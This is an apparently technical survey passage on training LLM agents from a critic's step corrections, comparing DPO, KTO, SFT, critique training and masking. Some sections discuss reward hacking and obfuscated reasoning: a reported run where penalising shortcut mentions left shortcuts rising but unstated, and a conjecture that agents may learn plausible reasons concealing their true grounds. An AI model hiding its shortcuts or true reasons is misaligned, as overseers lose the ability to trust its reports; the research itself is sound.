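Cai, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Smaller Models, Better Rejects*, found that another model's mistakes can work better as the rejected side than the student's own. They kept the chosen programs fixed, using ones by GPT-4o that passed their tests, and varied only who wrote the rejected, faulty ones. The students had between 7 and 72 billion parameters and had already gone through SFT on GPT-4o's programs. In all 18 combinations of a student and a smaller model, the student did better with the smaller model's faulty programs as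 rejects than with its own. A 14-billion-parameter student's score rose from 59.73% to 63.28% as the share of rejects written by a one-billion-parameter model rose from 0 to 100%.

Part of the gain did not depend on the particular mistake. When Cai and colleagues paired the faulty programs with the wrong prompts, the programs still worked better than gibberish of the same length. Versions of those programs with the words shuffled, which could no longer run, also beat gibberish. Training apparently moved the student away from a weak model's general way of writing code, which is also an authorship effect, though this one raised the score.

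They think DPO has little to contrast after SFT because the student's remaining failures share most of their features with correct programs. Among a single model's faulty programs, choosing those to which the student assigned lower probability gave better results, 63.14% against 61.88% in the clearest case. This fits the evidence that pairs of very similar versions are prone to likelihood displacement.

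The result may not carry over to agent steps, because it came from complete programs, and a one-billion-parameter model may make mistakes halfway through a booking that the student would never make. In CSO's comparison, the student's failures worked better as rejected sides than the expert's did, but a smaller model's failures weren't tested. *What Matters in Data for DPO?* (2025) suggests that the choice of rejected side is secondary, since the quality of the chosen responses affected the result much more than that of the rejected ones.

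A trainer could weaken the link between author and label by including some pairs in which the student's step is chosen and the critic's rejected. Some of these pairs can come from over-corrections. If rollouts show that the critic made a sound step worse, the trainer can reverse the pair instead of discarding it. By the formula for random flips, reversing 5% of the pairs would limit the margin that style alone can support to 2.94, and reversing 20% would limit it to 1.39. Unlike randomly flipped labels, these labels are correct, so the student can still reach a larger margin by learning what makes the chosen step better.

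### Caps and stratified sampling

The simplest way to reduce imbalance is to cap the number of examples from each task. *Training Software Engineering Agents and Verifiers with SWE-Gym* (2024) describes an agent that attempted each programming task 30 times and then trained on its own successful runs, most of which came from easy tasks. Capping the data at two runs per task gave slightly better results than the full dataset and made training faster, but a cap that is too low leaves too little data. *SWE-smith* (2025) allows three runs per task for the same reason, and *ZGCM-1* (2026) allows two per task from each of its two sources of command-line runs.

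These caps correct a bias towards easy tasks, which arises because the datasets consist wholly or mainly of successes. A correction dataset consists of repaired failures, so it is usually biased towards hard tasks. In the travel example, a cap of two pairs per failed run would leave 40, 240 and 280 pairs. This would halve the dataset and reduce trip planning's share from 75% to 50%.

The trainer's choice of which pairs to keep is also a form of selection. Keeping the first two corrections in each run would favour early steps. The SWE-Gym experiment gave priority to runs with the fewest turns, whereas Raoof and colleagues got better results by removing the shortest runs. A cap per task still leaves larger groups, such as code repositories, unevenly represented. The 5,000 runs in SWE-smith's final dataset come from 123 repositories, but 320 of the runs come from pandas alone.

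Stratified sampling fixes the share of each group directly. Raoof and colleagues ranked 95 sources of tasks and drew equal numbers from the best few, keeping the total at 10,000:

| Sources | Fixing software bugs (SWE-Bench Verified) | Command-line tasks (Terminal-Bench 2.0) | Average of three benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best source only | 30.67% | 4.49% | 16.65% |
| Best four, equally | 29.33% | 8.24% | 18.19% |

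The mixture lost about a point on software bugs and nearly doubled the score on command-line tasks. But with 100,000 runs, going from four sources to 16 lowered all three scores, probably because the added sources were worse.

Making the groups equal in size discards a lot of data when one group is small. The travel dataset has only 40 status pairs, so equal groups would leave 120 pairs in total and lose 89% of the data. Weighting avoids this loss by counting each status pair 21 times as much as a trip pair. But one wrong label among the status pairs then does as much damage as 21 among the trip pairs, and the student may memorise the 40 examples.

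Categories of equal size can still differ in difficulty. For a balanced version of their training set, Zhao, Jiang and colleagues matched the categories in size and in how often the model solved their tasks before training. Their main method trains a separate expert on each category, then has one student learn from all the experts. The final agent solved 86.19% of the tasks on SWE-bench Pro V2, 4.57 points more than the starting model.

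### Keeping the student's sound steps

None of these remedies restores the correct steps that the critic never saw. To include them, the trainer has to keep some of the student's good steps. A good step can be the chosen side of a pair if there is a worse alternative, such as another of the student's attempts at the same point. The safety results of Wang and colleagues favour using the student's text on both sides, but CSO did worse that way. However, those datasets replaced the expert's corrections, and adding good steps to the corrections has been tested less.

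KTO is convenient here because it needs no alternative. Every correction and every sound student step can count as desirable, and every corrected mistake as undesirable. The two classes will then differ in size, which the trainer can offset with KTO's class weights, $\lambda_D$ and $\lambda_U$. With $n_D$ desirable and $n_U$ undesirable examples, Ethayarajh and colleagues recommend

$$1 \le \frac{\lambda_D n_D}{\lambda_U n_U} \le \frac{3}{2}.$$

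If the 700 successful travel runs contain 3,500 sound steps, adding the 1,120 corrections makes 4,620 desirable examples against 1,120 undesirable ones. *KTO: Model Alignment as Prospect Theoretic Optimization* recommends keeping the ratio $\lambda_D n_D / (\lambda_U n_U)$ between 1 and 1.5, where $n_D$ and $n_U$ are the numbers of desirable and undesirable examples. With $\lambda_D = 1$, this gives a $\lambda_U$ between 2.75 and 4.13. For tasks where avoiding harm matters more than doing well, the paper suggests a ratio below 1.

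Ethayarajh and colleagues tested the weights by discarding 90% of the desirable examples from a dataset and raising $\lambda_D$ to 13.33 to compensate. A seven-billion-parameter model trained with KTO on the remaining data still did better than one trained with DPO on all the pairs. But $\lambda_D$ needs to be set carefully. On a balanced dataset, lowering it from 1 to 0.5 reduced another model's score on a set of hard reasoning tasks from 52.6 to 30.5, and raising it to 2 reduced the score to 45.3.

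Weights also can't replace missing examples. *Aligning Diffusion Language Models via Unpaired Preference Optimization* (2025) applied a version of KTO to these models and always weighted the two classes to count equally. Removing desirable examples still hurt results much more than removing undesirable ones. If the same holds for agent training, discarding the student's sound steps would hurt more than discarding some of its mistakes. Class weights only balance desirable steps against undesirable ones. In the travel example, trip planning would still carry 75% of the weight on undesirable steps unless the trainer also weighted the task types.

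## Correcting the written reasoning as well as the action

A critic may rewrite a step's reasoning as well as its action. In the flight task, the correction of step 2 changes a sort into a filter and replaces the sentence "The user wants the cheapest, so I should order them by price." Training on the pair therefore changes both what the student decides and how it explains its decisions.

### How the margin divides

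Let the student's step consist of reasoning $z$ and action $a$, and the critic's of $\tilde{z}$ and $\tilde{a}$. The agent writes its reasoning first, so the probability of a step is the probability of the reasoning times the probability of the action given that reasoning. The log-ratio is therefore a sum, and the margin has two parts:

$$m = \beta\Big[\underbrace{\ell(\tilde{z} \mid h) - \ell(z \mid h)}_{\text{reasoning}} + \underbrace{\ell(\tilde{a} \mid h, \tilde{z}) - \ell(a \mid h, z)}_{\text{action}}\Big].$$

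In the first worked example of DPO, the critic's version of step 2 had a log-ratio of +4 and the student's had −3. These might divide as follows:

| | Reasoning | Action | Whole step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Critic's version (chosen) | +3.5 | +0.5 | +4 |
| Student's version (rejected) | −2.6 | −0.4 | −3 |
| Difference | 6.1 | 0.9 | 7 |

With $\beta = 0.1$, the reasoning accounts for 0.61 of the 0.7 margin. The loss on the whole step is 0.40, but on the action alone it would be 0.65, barely below its starting value of 0.69.

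One cause is length. In *Fix How It Acts, Not How It Thinks*, Sandha, Bansal and Sundararajan (2026) trained a coding agent on steps whose reasoning had about twice as many tokens as their actions. The other cause is that an action's probability has little room to rise once the reasoning has stated the action. If the reference model gives the filter a probability of 0.9 after the critic's reasoning, the filter's log-ratio cannot exceed $\log(1/0.9)$, or about 0.11.

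The reasoning can usefully account for a large share of the preference margin, since it may contain the decision to filter. But it also carries the critic's vocabulary and tone, and any margin that comes from those leaves less training for the action. The rejected reasoning may also contain true statements, such as that the user wants the cheapest fare. Training on the pair makes the student less likely to write this, unless the critic keeps those opening words, in which case they cancel in the margin.

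Adjusting for length doesn't change this split. Chen and Yuille scale the preference coefficient by the length of the action, so that long actions don't dominate short ones. Scaling by the length of a whole step would shrink the reasoning and action parts of its log-ratio by the same factor. A trainer has to weight the two parts separately to change the split, and a weight of zero on the reasoning masks it.

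*Harness-Aware Distillation for Small Language Model Agents* (Choi, Moon and colleagues, 2026) is the closest test of such a mask. Its agents work inside a harness, software that lists the available actions, tracks where the agent has been and reports repeated failures. At each state the student reaches, a larger model proposes a step twice, once with the harness information and once without. The action proposed with the information is the chosen side of the preference pair, and the action proposed without it is the rejected side. Both actions are placed after the student's own reasoning, and the loss scores only the actions. Separately, the student is trained to imitate the larger model's full response, including its reasoning.

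With imitation alone, the student succeeded in 43.5% of ALFWorld games, averaged over familiar and unfamiliar tasks. Adding preference training on complete responses, including the reasoning, raised this to 53.4%, and comparing only the actions raised it to 57.4%. On unfamiliar tasks, the action-only version succeeded in 63.4% of games and the complete-response version in 59.7%, a difference of about five games. Including the reasoning therefore seems to have made preference training less effective, though still better than imitation alone.

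Choi and colleagues explain the gap by how a student can lower each loss. Suppose that the two sources choose each action equally often but reason in different styles. A loss on actions alone can't fall below its starting value of 0.69 on average, because the actions don't distinguish the sources. The student can still lower a loss on complete responses by learning to tell the two styles apart. Choi and colleagues also construct a small case in which changing only the reasoning in the rejected responses lowers the ideal student's probability of choosing the better action, given the same piece of reasoning, from 80% to 25%. They concede that a link between reasoning and action can also carry useful information.

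These pairs were not corrections, and one model wrote both sides. A critic and a student probably differ more in style, which could make the effect larger in correction pairs. The actions also followed different reasoning in the two versions of the loss, so the mask was not the only difference between them.

### Reasons written to hide their source

LEAP's critic has to use privileged information without revealing it, and this affects the reasoning more than the action. In an example from Choudhury and Sodhi, the task is to heat a mug, and the critic's prompt lists shelf 3 as the place to find one. The student looked by the toaster. The critic's corrected reasoning is that shelves and cabinets are common places for mugs, and its corrected action is to go to shelf 1. The reasoning is sensible, but it supports going to a cabinet equally well. The critic presumably chose a shelf because its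 prompt gave the mug's location, which the written reasoning leaves out.

A critic that has the answer can choose the action first and then write a reason that fits it. The same thing happens when a trainer asks a model to write the thoughts that might have led to recorded actions, such as a person's clicks. The student instead reasons first and then chooses an action that depends on that reasoning, which is how Xue and colleagues define their agent's policy.

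The written reasoning can still be good training data if it is enough to lead to the action, as "only refundable fares qualify" leads to the filter. The reason about mugs fits many places, so a student model trained on it won't explain in its reasoning why it picked one shelf over another.

A trainer could check whether the critic's reasoning accounts for its action by giving the student the history and that reasoning, then computing the probability the student assigns to the action. Applying the refundable-fare filter might have a probability of 95% after reasoning about refundable fares. Searching shelf 1 might have a probability of 10% if the room has ten shelves and cabinets and the reasoning doesn't say which to search. A low probability suggests that the action depends on something the reasoning omits, although the student may also be too weak to follow the argument. The reasoning also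 has to be realisable, because the check doesn't catch reasoning that states the answer. For example, "flight 17 is the cheapest refundable fare" makes booking flight 17 very likely.

Training on corrected reasoning could also make agents harder to oversee, because developers read an agent's reasoning to find out why it acted. A student trained on thousands of reasons that conceal their source might learn to give respectable explanations for actions it chose on other grounds. This is a conjecture, and LEAP's success rates can't settle it, because an agent can act well for reasons other than those it writes down.

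### Losing the mention and keeping the behaviour

Marking reasoning as rejected raises a different worry, for which Google has published some evidence. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run in which a penalty for reward hacking, or earning a high score without properly doing the task, accidentally reached the model's written reasoning. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) gives the details in a passage that Cheng (2026) reproduces in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*. The run was small and not part of any production model, so the finding doesn't describe how Gemini 4 Argon was trained.

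Open discussion of shortcuts, measured by how often related terms appeared in the reasoning, fell by 61% over the run, but signs of shortcuts in the model's solutions rose by 26%. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. In a comparable run where the reasoning was no longer visible to the grader, mentions stayed roughly constant, which suggests that the penalty caused the fall. The model still mentioned most of its shortcuts at the end, so its reasoning had become less informative but not useless.

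For example, suppose a shortcut earns 1 point and the grader subtracts 2 whenever it detects one. A shortcut stated in the reasoning scores −1, while an unstated one that goes undetected scores +1. Reinforcement learning tries many responses and strengthens those that score well, so it can find and reinforce the unstated shortcut.

DPO on a fixed set of correction pairs never scores the student's new responses, so it doesn't reward the student for leaving a mistake unstated so that it escapes notice. The chosen response also demonstrates a different action, which a penalty alone does not. Many of the errors that a critic corrects are honest mistakes. For example, the flight agent gets no extra reward for sorting by price without saying so.

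A milder version of the same result could still arise by another route. The probability of an action is its probability after each possible piece of reasoning, averaged over how often the student writes each one. In this invented example, training makes the original reasoning eight times rarer in both outcomes:

| Reasoning at step 2 | Chance of a plain sort after it | How often before training | How often after, good outcome | How often after, bad outcome |
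|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Order them by price" | 95% | 80% | 10% | 10% |
| "Tidy up this list first" | 90% | 15% | 10% | 60% |
| "Only refundable fares qualify" | 2% | 5% | 80% | 30% |
| Overall chance of a plain sort | – | 90% | 20% | 64% |

In the bad outcome, the student rarely writes that it is ordering by price, but it still does so in nearly two thirds of runs, mostly after a vague remark. This is likelihood displacement within the reasoning. Checking only whether the old sentence is gone would not distinguish the two outcomes, so the trainer has to measure the actions too.

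Some pairs are much closer to Google's case. Suppose that at step 3 the student writes, "I haven't checked whether this fare is refundable, but I'll book it." The critic rewrites this as "This fare suits the user" and leaves the booking unchanged. Because both versions take the same action, the pair teaches the student only to omit the admission. A trainer can find such pairs by comparing the actions, and should discard those whose rewrite only removes a candid statement.

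Repeated rounds can also bring back the pressure to conceal. If the critic looks for errors mainly by reading the reasoning, it is less likely to correct a mistake that has a plausible explanation. The next student then learns least about the mistakes with the most plausible explanations. Selecting runs by their outcome, as LEAP does, reduces this risk but doesn't remove it, because the critic still decides which steps to change within a failed run.

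### Errors that begin in the reasoning

A wrong action often follows from wrong reasoning, and correcting only the action leaves the two inconsistent. In step 2, the chosen version would contain the reasoning "I should order them by price" followed by an action that filters for refundable fares. A student trained on many such steps could learn that its actions needn't follow from its reasoning. That would make the agent harder to monitor, and perhaps worse at its task, since reasoning helps only if the action depends on it.

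Correcting the reasoning doesn't guarantee that the action will follow from it. *TCPO* (2025) applies preference training to the reasoning of agents that act in physical or simulated surroundings, and adds a constraint that ties the action to the reasoning before it. Without the constraint, the model often reasoned plausibly and then produced an invalid action unrelated to its analysis.

Sometimes the reasoning is sound and only the action is wrong. Sandha and colleagues argue that capable coding agents often reason well and fail through small missteps, such as submitting work in the wrong format, repeating a command that has already failed or declaring a task finished too early. If the flight agent decides to filter for refundable fares and then misspells the command, the critic should correct the command and keep the reasoning. In step 2 of the example, the reasoning overlooks a condition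 the user set, so both the reasoning and the action need to change.

### Three ways to build the pair

The trainer can score everything that the critic changed, have the critic edit only the action, or let it edit both and mask the reasoning in the loss:

| Option | What the loss compares | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Edit both and score both | The critic's reasoning and action with the student's | The reasoning can dominate, and the student's own reasoning becomes less likely |
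| Edit the action only | Two actions after the student's reasoning | The chosen action may contradict the reasoning |
| Edit both and mask the reasoning | Two actions, each after its own reasoning | The student may never write the reasoning that leads to the chosen action |

No study seems to have compared these options on a critic's correction pairs, so the choice has to be based on related experiments and on how the loss works.

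If the critic edits only the action, the preferred and rejected responses have the same reasoning, which cancels exactly in the preference margin. The margin then compares only the actions, so training does not directly penalise the agent's written reasoning.

Masking the reasoning out of the loss causes two problems. The chosen and rejected actions follow different reasoning, so they no longer share the same context, and the normalizing term $Z$ in the derivation of DPO doesn't cancel. The loss also doesn't train the student to write the critic's reasoning. The student may learn to filter after "only refundable fares qualify" but continue to write "order them by price".

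Nor does a mask keep the reasoning as it was, because the reasoning and the action depend on the same weights. Sandha and colleagues deal with this in SFT. They put the imitation loss on the action, including the token that ends the reasoning and the one that ends the turn, and add a penalty if the reasoning drifts. If $R$ is the average log-ratio between the original model and the student over a run's reasoning tokens, the penalty is proportional to

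$$e^R - R - 1,$$

which is zero at $R = 0$ and grows in both directions. Changes that offset each other within a run go unpenalised. A model with 120 billion parameters improved from 60.7 to 69.1 on Terminal-Bench 2.1 with this recipe. The recipe also included a way to make small updates survive when the finished weights are rounded for storage, so the gain doesn't show what the mask contributed. The data were a stronger model's successful runs, with no rejected steps.

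The design of Choi and colleagues suggests a compromise for correction pairs. The student would imitate the critic's reasoning and action through SFT, while the preference loss would compare only the two actions, each placed after the student's own reasoning. The student would still learn from the critic's better reasoning, but its own reasoning would never appear as a rejected response. In their experiments, the rejected action was worth keeping, since average success fell from 57.4% to 52.4% when the student imitated the chosen action after its own reasoning without comparing it to the rejected one. The compromise doesn't make the critic's reasons more honest, and some chosen actions would still conflict with the reasoning before them. A trainer could drop those pairs from the preference loss and keep their corrections for SFT.

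## Preference pairs compared with other uses of the same corrections

The compromise above uses each correction twice, once as text to imitate and once as one side of a preference pair. Imitation alone may be enough, since a correction is a good step that the student can copy. A critic can also supply critiques, verdicts or probabilities, which require other kinds of training.

### SFT, DPO and KTO on LEAP's corrections

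Choudhury and Sodhi expected preference training on the corrections to improve the student too. They tested this on ALFWorld with one round of LEAP, starting each method from the same student:

| Training | Familiar games won | Actions per game | Unfamiliar games won |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting student) | 68.6% | 16.9 | 65.7% |
| DPO, β = 0.1 | 74.3% | 15.7 | 71.6% |
| DPO, β = 0.01 | 74.3% | 15.6 | 70.9% |
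| KTO | 87.1% | 11.6 | 88.1% |
| SFT | 96.4% | 10.5 | 91.0% |

On the 140 familiar games, the student trained with DPO won eight more than the starting student, and the one trained with SFT won 39 more. Choudhury and Sodhi suggest that SFT uses the corrections more aggressively because it favors the corrected step over every alternative, while DPO favors it only over the step the student took.

They used KTO to test this explanation. They set the weight on desirable examples to 1 and the weight on undesirable ones to 0, so the student's mistakes dropped out of the loss and KTO became a kind of SFT. This version came close to SFT on unfamiliar games, with a gap of about four games. The result fits their explanation, but switching from DPO to KTO changed the loss function as well as removing the rejected steps. A KTO run with both weights above zero would have helped separate the two effects.

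The ALFWorld prompt may also have put DPO at a disadvantage. It requires the critic to write a corrected version of every step in a failed run. As a result, many pairs probably consisted of a sound student step and the critic's rewording of it. The reworded step is still a good target for SFT, but DPO also makes the student's sound step less likely.

The test covered one environment, one round and two values of $\beta$, so it doesn't show that DPO is generally the weaker method. Li and colleagues got large gains from DPO with an agent already trained with SFT, using corrections that had passed a rollout.

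Other comparisons that keep the rewritten text the same give mixed results. With CLAIR's revisions of single answers, SFT and DPO produced equally small gains and APO-zero produced a far larger one, so the choice of preference loss mattered more than the choice between SFT and DPO. *Dependency-Aware Trajectory Refinement for Efficient Multi-Turn Agent Fine-Tuning* tested five kinds of edited runs, both as SFT data and in preference pairs. For four of the five, SFT on the edited runs gave higher average accuracy than SFT on the unedited runs followed by DPO on the pairs. But those edits removed redundant steps instead of correcting mistakes, and DPO shortened the agent's runs far more than SFT did.

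### Training on the critique as well

A corrected action shows the student what to do, but not what was wrong with its own action. Zeng and colleagues add the explanation in a method called Critique-Augmented Agentic Fine-Tuning (CAFT). The critic, Gemma 4 31B, sees the reference actions and grading criteria. It judges each step of the student's run and, if a step is wrong, writes a one-sentence critique and a corrected action. The trainer then builds two kinds of SFT example:

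| Student's step | Context | Text to learn | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | The history | The student's own step | 0.1 |
| Wrong | The history, the wrong step, and a message that a coach has flagged it | The critique, then the corrected action | 1 |

In the flight task, the context would end with the student's sort and the coach's message. The student would learn to write something like "I sorted all the fares without checking which were refundable", followed by the filter. The filter is what the agent should have done instead of the sort, so the example needs no observation from after either action. During testing, the student works as an ordinary agent without a coach.

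The main experiment compares several uses of the same annotated runs. The simplest trains on the corrected action alone, with the mistake removed from the context. The others keep the mistake and the coach's message, and train on the correction, the critique or both. Zeng and colleagues tested each student on 60 customer-service tasks from τ²-bench and 100 shopping tasks from WebShop, with 16 attempts per task. The table gives success rates in per cent:

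| Student | Start | Both (CAFT) | Critique only | Correction, mistake kept | Correction, mistake removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **τ²-bench** | | | | | |
| Gemma 4 E2B | 24.5 | 46.6 | 42.6 | 37.0 | 35.9 |
| Gemma 4 E4B | 42.4 | 52.1 | 53.2 | 49.3 | 49.7 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 65.1 | 69.4 | 69.4 | 67.0 | 66.7 |
| Nemotron 3 Nano 4B | 47.8 | 60.3 | 59.3 | 57.6 | 52.1 |
| **WebShop** | | | | | |
| Gemma 4 E2B | 43.1 | 65.3 | 60.3 | 55.9 | 54.6 |
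| Gemma 4 E4B | 42.1 | 62.6 | 59.5 | 58.0 | 59.2 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 53.1 | 61.0 | 60.4 | 57.9 | 59.6 |
| Nemotron 3 Nano 4B | 24.3 | 58.9 | 54.8 | 37.1 | 31.6 |

CAFT did better than the plain corrected action in all eight rows, by an average of 8.4 points, or 5.6 without Nemotron's result on WebShop. Keeping the mistake in the context alone made little difference in most rows, so the gain came mainly from the critique.

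More surprisingly, training on the critique alone beat training on the correction alone in every row, although those students never saw the corrected action for a flagged step. Zeng and colleagues say that this still lacks a theoretical explanation. One possibility is that a critique names the condition that the action violated, such as "refundable", which applies to many tasks, while a corrected action applies only to one screen. A critique can also imply the correction. For example, saying that the student ignored the refundable condition comes close to saying that it should have filtered for refundable options.

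The trainer kept only steps that the critic judged to have affected the outcome, because the critic otherwise tended to flag almost everything. Leaving out the student's own correct steps lowered Nemotron's score on τ²-bench from 60.3% to 53.2%. Raising their weight from 0.1 to 0.5 lowered it to 54.7%, perhaps because copying the student's existing behavior then dominated the loss. Corrections therefore seem to work better when combined with a small amount of the student's correct behavior than when used alone.

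Good critiques depended on privileged information. Without it, success on τ²-bench fell by 12.4 points for Gemma 4 E2B, 7.4 for E4B and 2.6 for Nemotron, and both Gemma students did worse than students trained only on the corrected actions from a critic that had the information. When the critic kept the privileged information but received a minimal prompt instead of detailed instructions, success fell less, by 2.7 points on average.

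None of the versions used preference pairs, so the experiment doesn't show whether CAFT is better than DPO. The two could be combined. *Reinforcing Step-level Reasoning for Effective Self-Correction in LLMs* (2026) does this for reasoning problems. The chosen side of each pair contains a signal that the previous step was wrong, a teacher's explanation of the error, and the corrected step.

### Results with different training runs

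Other experiments with CAFT change both the training runs and what the student learns from them. On WebShop, copying the critic's own successful runs made the small students worse, and they ended more than 40 points behind those trained with CAFT. On τ²-bench, copying the critic's successful runs worked slightly better than CAFT for the two small Gemma students, and an equal mixture of the two kinds of data worked better still, at 53.7% and 60.1%. CAFT alone worked best for Nemotron.

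A second round on newly collected runs raised WebShop success by another 5.3 points on average. On τ²-bench, it helped the two small Gemma students and hurt the other two. Repeated rounds with the same critic may also leave mistakes that it misses. When Zeng and colleagues let the critic correct the agents during WebShop tasks, it made fewer corrections to the students trained with CAFT than to the original ones, but the trained students succeeded less often with this help (68–75% compared with 80–81%).

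CAFT also gave a better starting point for reinforcement learning in a test with one student on τ²-bench. After 300 training steps, the student scored about five points higher on unseen tasks when it started from CAFT than when it started from the original model or from training on copied expert runs. Starting from the copied runs raised the reward during training, but the improvement didn't carry over to new tasks.

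### Masking the harmful steps

Some methods use only the critic's verdicts and need no corrections. Slinko, Zavidnyi and colleagues (2026), in *Step Rejection Fine-Tuning*, start from a stronger model's runs on programming tasks, many of which failed. A critic labels each step of a failed run as good, unnecessary or harmful. The trainer then gives the harmful steps zero weight in the SFT loss:

$$\mathcal{L} = -\sum_t w_t \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid h_t), \qquad w_t = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{if step } t \text{ is harmful,} \\ 1 & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

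The harmful steps stay in the context of later steps, so if the agent recovers from a mistake, the student learns the recovery without learning to make the mistake. JetBrains Research's *Step Rejection Fine-Tuning*, a blog post about the same work, says that deleting the harmful steps would create situations that never occurred.

The experiments used 5,000 successful and 5,000 failed runs, with Claude 4 Sonnet as the critic and a student with 32 billion parameters:

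| Training data | Problems solved on SWE-bench Verified |
|---|---|
| None | 7.0% |
| Failed runs | 28.5% |
| Failed runs, masked | 29.7% |
| Successful and failed runs | 28.5% |
| Successful runs only | 30.9% |
| Successful runs and masked failed runs | 32.2% |
| Both, with both masked | 29.4% |

On the same set of runs, masking the failed ones raised the student's score by about one point when it trained on them alone and by 3.7 points when it also trained on successful runs. Training on successful runs and masked failed runs together beat training on successful runs alone by 1.3 points, but it also used twice as many runs. Slinko and colleagues report a 95% confidence interval of 0.4 to 2.3 points for this lead. The lead is still small, since two models trained on the same data with different random seeds differed by about 1.1 points.

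On 444 steps labelled by hand, the critic flagged only 28% of the harmful ones, and 60% of the steps it flagged were harmful. The critic's errors do less harm with masking than with preference training. If the critic wrongly flags a good step, masking loses one training example, while a preference pair would teach the student to avoid that step. Wrongly flagged steps may also explain why masking the successful runs lowered the result.

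Some faulty steps can be masked without a critic. *SWE-Lego* (2026) finds them by searching the environment's output for error messages, and reports a gain of over two points from masking them. This method would miss the mistake in the flight task, because sorting by price produces no error message.

Masking also can't show the student a better step. In the failed booking, a good critic would mask the sort, the purchase and the false report, leaving the student only the first search to learn from.

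### Success that depends on the critique

Another way to use a critique is to let the student read it and try the task again. If the second attempt succeeds, the trainer can remove the critique from the context and train on that attempt. *ICRL* (Lin, Yu and colleagues, 2026) explains why this doesn't transfer cleanly to acting without the critique. The student sampled the successful attempt $y$ from $\pi(y \mid q, c)$, where $q$ is the task and $c$ the critique. Without the critique, it samples from $\pi(y \mid q)$, under which the same steps may be very unlikely. Training with the critique still in the context teaches the student to follow critiques, and simply deleting it biases the reinforcement-learning update.

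ICRL deletes the critique and weights each token $y_t$ of the successful attempt by

$$w_t = \frac{\pi(y_t \mid q, y_{<t})}{\pi(y_t \mid q, c, y_{<t})},$$

up to a maximum. Suppose that the student writes "filter" with a probability of 90% after a critique about refundable fares and 9% without it. That word gets a weight of 0.1, while a word that is equally likely either way gets a weight of 1. The method is cautious, because the words that the student most needs to learn begin with the least weight. In training, the average weight started below 1 and rose as the student became more likely to take such steps unaided.

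The mismatch lowered success rates modestly in these experiments. An eight-billion-parameter model trained with ICRL succeeded in 90.5% of ALFWorld games and 76.0% of WebShop tasks. Without the weights it reached 88.0% and 73.0%, above the 82.5% and 71.5% from ordinary reinforcement learning without critiques.

ICRL also trains the critic, rewarding it when the student's next attempt improves. Its critiques averaged 57 tokens on ALFWorld and helped the student about as much as a 32-billion-parameter model's critiques, which averaged 527.

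A preference pair can have the same mismatch if its chosen side came from a student that had read feedback, as in SafeBranch, or from a critic with privileged information. CAFT seems to avoid most of this mismatch. Its students also train with a message they don't get in testing, but the message says only that the last step was wrong. The useful information is in the critique, which the student has to write itself.

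### Supervising chosen turns token by token

On-policy distillation also trains the student on steps it wrote itself, but it doesn't use a written correction. At each token, a teacher model gives its probabilities for the next token, and training moves the student's probabilities towards them. *A Few Teacher Steps Go a Long Way* (2026) points out that closed models behind an API don't provide these probabilities, whereas SFT needs only text. DPO on corrections also needs only text from the critic, since the probabilities it uses come from the student and its frozen copy.

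Applying this to every token of a long run can punish a good step for being worded differently from the teacher's. It can also rely on a teacher that is itself unsure after several of the student's mistakes. Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *SAGE-OPD*, therefore choose which turns to supervise. After seeing what the environment returned, the teacher labels each turn "skip", "weak" or "strong", which gives an intervention weight $i_t$ of 0, 0.5 or 1. Clear failures, such as a malformed action, automatically count as strong. The loss on the turn is then multiplied by

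$$s_t = i_t\, c_t,$$

where $c_t$ is the average probability that the teacher gives to its own most likely token over the turn. A strong intervention by a teacher with an average confidence of 0.8 has a weight of 0.8. Finally, the method rescales the loss so that skipping turns doesn't weaken training overall.

The table shows success on unfamiliar ALFWorld games:

| Student and teacher (parameters) | Every turn | Chosen turns | Chosen turns, weighted by confidence |
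|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6B and 8B | 56.7% | 62.7% | 61.9% |
| 1.7B and 8B | 61.9% | 66.4% | 70.2% |
| 0.6B and 32B | 68.7% | 67.2% | 70.9% |
| 1.7B and 32B | 74.9% | 79.1% | 73.9% |

Choosing turns helped in three of the four cases, but adding the confidence weight and rescaling helped in only two. The benefit was less clear in simulated science experiments, where success stayed below 8% for every student, and on search questions, where average accuracy changed by less than one point.

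Distillation can lower the probability of a mistake, because the teacher gives the mistake little probability. But it shows less of the alternative than a correction does. Suppose the student writes "sort" where "filter" would have been better. The teacher can give "filter" a higher probability at that word, but its probabilities for the following words depend on the student having written "sort", so they don't show the rest of the correct command.

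### What the rejected side adds

SFT on a correction also makes the student's mistake less likely, because probabilities have to sum to one. Suppose that the student chooses among complete steps and has a separate adjustable score for each, which the model turns into probabilities. One update of SFT on the corrected step lowers the score of every other step in proportion to its current probability. DPO lowers only the rejected step and leaves the others' scores alone. Here is the push on "sort by price" when the correction is "filter for refundable fares", before multiplying DPO's push by $\beta$ and the pair's weight:

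| Situation | Filter | Sort | Other steps | SFT's push on the sort | DPO's push on the sort |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The sort is a habit | 5% | 80% | 15% | −0.80 | −1 |
| The sort is one mistake among many | 5% | 20% | 75% | −0.20 | −1 |
| The sort persists after SFT | 75% | 20% | 5% | −0.20 | −1 |

In the first case, SFT already makes the mistake much less likely, so the rejected side adds little. In the second, the rejected side singles out the sort, but SFT also makes the other steps less likely, which is useful if most of them are wrong too. This may partly explain why SFT did so well on ALFWorld. When an agent is looking for a mug, lowering the probability of one wrong cupboard still leaves many other places to search.

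The third case favours a preference pair. The student usually takes the right step, and SFT's push on the remaining mistake has become weak. DPO's push starts at full strength, because it measures the margin from the beginning of preference training. (In a real model the steps share weights, so the pushes interfere and can cause likelihood displacement.)

*Sequent-Prover* (Ganguly, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports results that fit this case. Its agents answer questions by writing logical formulas and checking them with a solver. After SFT on successful runs, DPO trained the agents to prefer such runs to failed ones and to runs that reached the right answer on weak formal evidence. The share of problems that a four-billion-parameter model solved in all four attempts rose from 64.1% to 89.2% with SFT, then to 91.7% with DPO. For a 27-billion-parameter model, it fell from 97.7% to 97.1% with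 SFT, then rose to 98.6% with DPO. These pairs compared whole runs rather than corrections. The rejected runs were also data that SFT hadn't used, so the extra gain can't be credited to the preference loss alone.

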